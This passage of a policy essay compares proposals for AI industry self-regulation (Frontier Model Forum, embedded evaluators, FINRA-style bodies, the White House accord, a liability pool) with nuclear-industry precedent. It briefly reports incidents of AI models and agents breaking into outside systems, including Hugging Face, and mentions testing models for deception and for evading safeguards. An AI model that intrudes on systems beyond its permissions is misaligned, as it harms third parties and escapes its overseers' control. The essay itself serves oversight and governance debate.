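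| Agreed idea of good operation | Common engineering standards | No settled way to measure a model's dangers |

In the October 2026 opinion piece *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj argues that the largest AI firms are "hostages of one another" and can follow the nuclear industry's example of self-regulation. He considers government regulation essential, but thinks companies should act voluntarily before an incident shuts down a power grid or water system and they lose their credibility.

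The AI firms that Bhardwaj describes as hostages are in a different position from the utilities Rees described. Utilities feared that voters and regulators would punish them for another company's accident. Bhardwaj mainly worries that when one AI firm pushes ahead recklessly, the others feel compelled to follow. A company under that pressure has a reason to move faster, and it gains from inspecting a rival only if the inspection can slow the rival down.

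The 2026 incidents had some consequences beyond the four companies that had disclosed break-ins by their models. xAI and Nvidia, which were not among the four, signed new safety commitments at the White House in September. But investors and customers stayed with the industry, so developers have little evidence yet that a competitor's failure could ruin them.

The US government has shown that it can stop a model. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), export controls in June led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the demands excessive, and officials lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations. When the NRC closed Peach Bottom, it gave weight to faults that INPO had already found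 there. Export controls are not tied to an inspector's findings in this way, so they give developers little reason to listen to inspectors.

Insurers would also need a way to price AI risk. They can price a nuclear plant's risk from INPO's rating and decades of operating records, but AI has no such rating and has not yet had a catastrophic claim. The largest developers can also afford to go without cover for most losses, whereas a utility in 1980 could hardly risk running an uninsured reactor.

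Agreement on good practice may be easier to reach than it looks. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models quickly reach the top scores on existing tests, test results lack stated margins of error, and a certificate goes out of date when the developer changes the model. They therefore advise a standards body to certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model. INPO's teams worked in much the same way, watching how people ran a plant rather than recalculating the odds of a core melt. An inspector can check whether a company reads its monitoring alerts without knowing exactly how dangerous its newest model is.

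### Why rivals hide their failures

AI developers may have more reason than utilities did to keep their failures private, because their customers can switch to a competitor the same day, which a utility's customers could not do. A frank account of a failure may also reveal how the company trains its models or what an unreleased model can do. Google, for example, confirmed its model's break-ins only after a newspaper asked.

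Lawyers also have reason to advise AI companies against writing candid reports for a rival's inspectors. State attorneys general, a Senate subcommittee and the Federal Trade Commission have all sought companies' records, and any of them could ask for such a report. INPO's reports were easier to protect because a court let the NRC keep them secret and utilities had few competitors who could profit from a leak.

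Warnings can also fail inside a company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders. INPO deals with this problem by bypassing the chief executive and going to the board. An AI institute would need the same access, and boards willing to act on what it told them.

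American antitrust law is another obstacle because it forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Companies can probably share the details of a security flaw without breaking this law, but an agreement to delay new models might look like a cartel restricting supply. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) wants Congress to create an exception for safety coordination. Thomas suggests that, until it does, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law meant for national emergencies and military supply, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability.

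Competitors can cooperate on safety. Airlines compete for passengers, yet since 1976 American pilots and mechanics have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A similar scheme for AI would let engineers describe a failure without telling competitors whose model was involved, though competitors could often guess because there are so few frontier developers.

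*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford study by Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, using incident statistics, company and regulatory documents, and case histories. They think voluntary initiatives can make good use of frontier AI firms' expertise and money, and they make five recommendations to industry groups and two to national regulators. But airlines and utilities both had a regulator that could ground aircraft or close plants, so their record is weaker evidence about what AI companies would achieve without one.

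### Who already looks inside

The Frontier Model Forum, one of the groups the Oxford study addresses, is the industry's main body for cooperation on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members support safety research, develop common good practice and, under a 2025 agreement, share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. INPO circulates lessons from faults in a similar way. The founders did not give the Forum INPO's other main tools, which are inspections by people from rival companies and ratings that every chief executive can see.

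Outside evaluators have been given more access to two of the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

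OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers the organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Outsiders will learn more from these arrangements than Pennsylvanians did from INPO's confidential reports on Peach Bottom. METR also works inside both companies, so its staff may recognise a weakness at one that they have seen at the other, although confidentiality could limit what they can pass on. The evaluators also have less leverage than INPO, because no insurer raises a developer's premium after a bad report and no regulator is waiting to act on it. They work there only at the companies' invitation. Nguyen and colleagues propose tying a developer's funding for evaluation to several years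 of guaranteed access, including to unreleased models, so that the developer could not quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

### A self-regulator with legal powers

Most American proposals in 2026 were modelled on finance instead of nuclear power. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, industry-funded body that, unlike INPO, has the legal power to write and enforce rules for firms that buy and sell securities. Those firms have to join. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA and can change its rules.

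The best-known version is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July. It proposes a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry, with independent technical experts on its board. The body would choose a set of tests and treat any model that scored above a threshold as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit such models up to 30 days before release. Examiners would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, deception, and attempts to get round safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger seemed serious enough.

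INPO concentrates on daily operation, but Hassabis's plan concentrates on the finished product. This is a serious gap because a review before release may come too late to prevent incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The plan encourages developers to maintain strong internal security and vet important staff, but it does not specify who would check that they do.

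Thomas, who had proposed a FINRA for AI in April, specifies much of what Hassabis leaves out. His examiners would audit a developer's work from the choice of training data onwards and would test models that only the developer's own staff use. Each company would appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the self-regulator. A committee of these officers from all the companies could report new dangers directly to the self-regulator's board, which would have a majority of independent members. The officers and their committee are the part of his design closest to INPO, because they would give safety staff at rival companies a common profession.

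He also thinks competition could be useful. Any given rule costs some companies more than others, so some developer will usually want it enforced against its rivals. This could make inspections stricter than INPO's, but companies might also press for rules mainly because they hurt a competitor.

The AI industry could easily afford expert staff. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for an experienced AI engineer's pay. At that rate, an institute with 300 engineers, about as many people as INPO employs, would spend $300 million a year on pay. That is 0.05 per cent of the $600 billion that analysts expected American companies to invest in AI in 2026. He would raise the money through a levy on companies that supply computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to stop paying.

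### From the White House plan to the accord

Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). His timing seemed good because the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a similar proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and the president's chief of staff was reviewing that proposal in July. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who seldom agree, both praised Hassabis's plan.

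Government officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulator, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. A month later, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to create a body modelled on FINRA themselves, according to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Without a law behind it, such a body could not make other developers join or obey, so it would have no more formal power than INPO.

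On 29 September the White House settled for a voluntary one-page accord, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which President Trump called "morally binding". He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). That phrase fits INPO better than the accord, which relies mainly on companies' internal controls, outside auditors and boards. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would keep to self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

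On 3 December the companies and the leaders of Trump's AI task force set deadlines for the accord's four main goals, though *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". The companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives January dates for standards on internal controls and for reviews by boards. A company that misses a deadline will be embarrassed and may anger the president, but it will face no penalty under the accord.

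### The case for a public regulator

Several critics think companies should not have this much say in their own supervision. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulators but argues from the history of finance that they cannot replace public oversight. In nuclear-news' *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), a reprint from The Lever, Matt Stoller argues that letting AI developers decide how to govern AI is a more immediate danger than the machines themselves. He would apply ordinary law, such as negligence and fraud rules, to the people in charge. Conley (2026), in *‘Hit the Brakes’*, reports that when Amodei called in September for slower development, progressive lawmakers replied that Congress and regulators should lead the effort.

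Much of the objection is about money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and many of the ratings proved far too generous. Auditors chosen and paid by AI companies would have a similar conflict of interest. FINRA guards against this with a board on which public members outnumber industry members 12 to 10. But Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority, which would undo a safeguard dating from a 1996 enforcement case against its predecessor.

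*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is the most detailed alternative. It proposes that the federal government set minimum safety standards and examine every frontier developer from the start, with a permanent team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Private inspectors could take over some of the work later, if enough good ones existed. In an emergency, officials could halt training or recall a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Standards could rise but not fall, so a developer could not weaken its promises when a rival pulled ahead.

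Some company leaders also want government authority behind the rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei favours a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the authority from its first day to block a model's release.

| Proposal | Who sets the standards | What inspectors check | Who can stop a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | INPO, with its members' help | How people run working plants | Company boards and the NRC |
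| Hassabis | A standards body under federal oversight | Models shortly before release | The body, once its tests become compulsory |
| Thomas | A self-regulator, with a federal agency's approval | Models and company practices from training onwards | The self-regulator and the agency |
| White House accord | The companies, with the task force | Internal controls | The companies themselves |
| ARI | The federal government | Models and company practices | The government, subject to the courts |

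Thomas doubts that Congress would let a government agency pay $1 million salaries or write rules quickly enough. He also points out that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so a public regulator would be open to political pressure. There is some evidence for this concern. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials asked staff at the federal centre that tests AI models to report informally to the White House, which raised doubts about the centre's independence.

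Experience in the nuclear industry suggests that it is better to have both an industry institute and a regulator. INPO was first to notice the trouble at Peach Bottom but could not correct it alone. An AI institute with expert inspectors would probably fail in the same way if it had no regulator behind it, and a regulator might miss such problems without expert inspectors.

### What a shared bill would cost each developer

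Lawmakers could create a shared penalty directly by making frontier developers pay for one another's accidents, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactor owners. To decide who pays, they could use ARI's definition of a frontier developer, which covers companies that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

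Suppose that five developers meet this test, that each carries $500 million of insurance, and that one of them causes an incident with $20.5 billion of damage. Its insurance pays the first $500 million, and the five companies share the rest equally:

($20.5 billion − $0.5 billion) / 5 = $4 billion each.

Suppose each developer has a 2 per cent chance of causing such an incident in any year, though nobody knows the real figure. Without a pool, a developer that had to pay for all its own damage would lose an average of $400 million a year (0.02 × $20 billion) and nothing from its rivals' incidents. If all five developers shared the damage equally, each would pay an average of $80 million a year for its own incidents (0.02 × $4 billion) and $320 million for those of the other four (4 × 0.02 × $4 billion).

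| Rule | Responsible developer pays | Each of the others pays | Expected yearly cost of own accidents | Expected yearly cost of others' accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | $20 billion | Nothing | $400 million | Nothing |
| Equal shares | $4 billion | $4 billion | $80 million | $320 million |
| Responsible developer pays half | $10 billion | $2.5 billion | $200 million | $200 million |

*Payments beyond the first $500 million, which insurance covers.*

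The pool leaves each developer's total expected cost at $400 million, but with equal shares, four-fifths of that cost depends on how careful its competitors are. An institute with a yearly wage bill of $300 million would cost each of the five developers $60 million a year. For each developer, the institute would pay for itself if it cut the chance of an accident at the other four by about 19 per cent, even if it did nothing for the developer's own safety. If the developer responsible for an accident paid half the cost, the institute would need to cut that chance by 30 per cent.

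The charge would also offset the benefit of a rival's disgrace. If customers moved $5 billion of yearly spending from the responsible company to the other four, each would gain $1.25 billion a year in sales. At that rate, each company would need more than three years of extra sales to make up for a $4 billion charge.

With equal shares, a careless company would pay only a fifth of the uninsured damage it caused. An AI developer would also still have its model afterwards, whereas a reactor owner risks losing its plant. Making the responsible company pay half is a reasonable compromise, though it gives the others less reason to inspect it.

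Even a $4 billion charge would be small for the largest developers. In September OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and the charge would be 0.3 per cent of that. A political reaction that took 1 per cent off the company's value would cost its owners $14 billion. The nuclear charge was not why utilities founded INPO. A liability pool would probably strengthen an AI institute that developers already wanted, but a charge of this size might not persuade them to found one.

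The pool would also leave out some companies whose accidents could hurt its members. An American court would struggle to collect from a Chinese developer, and a small firm that retrained someone else's published model would fall below ARI's threshold. If a criminal used a model to attack a power grid, the developers would argue over whether the accident was theirs.
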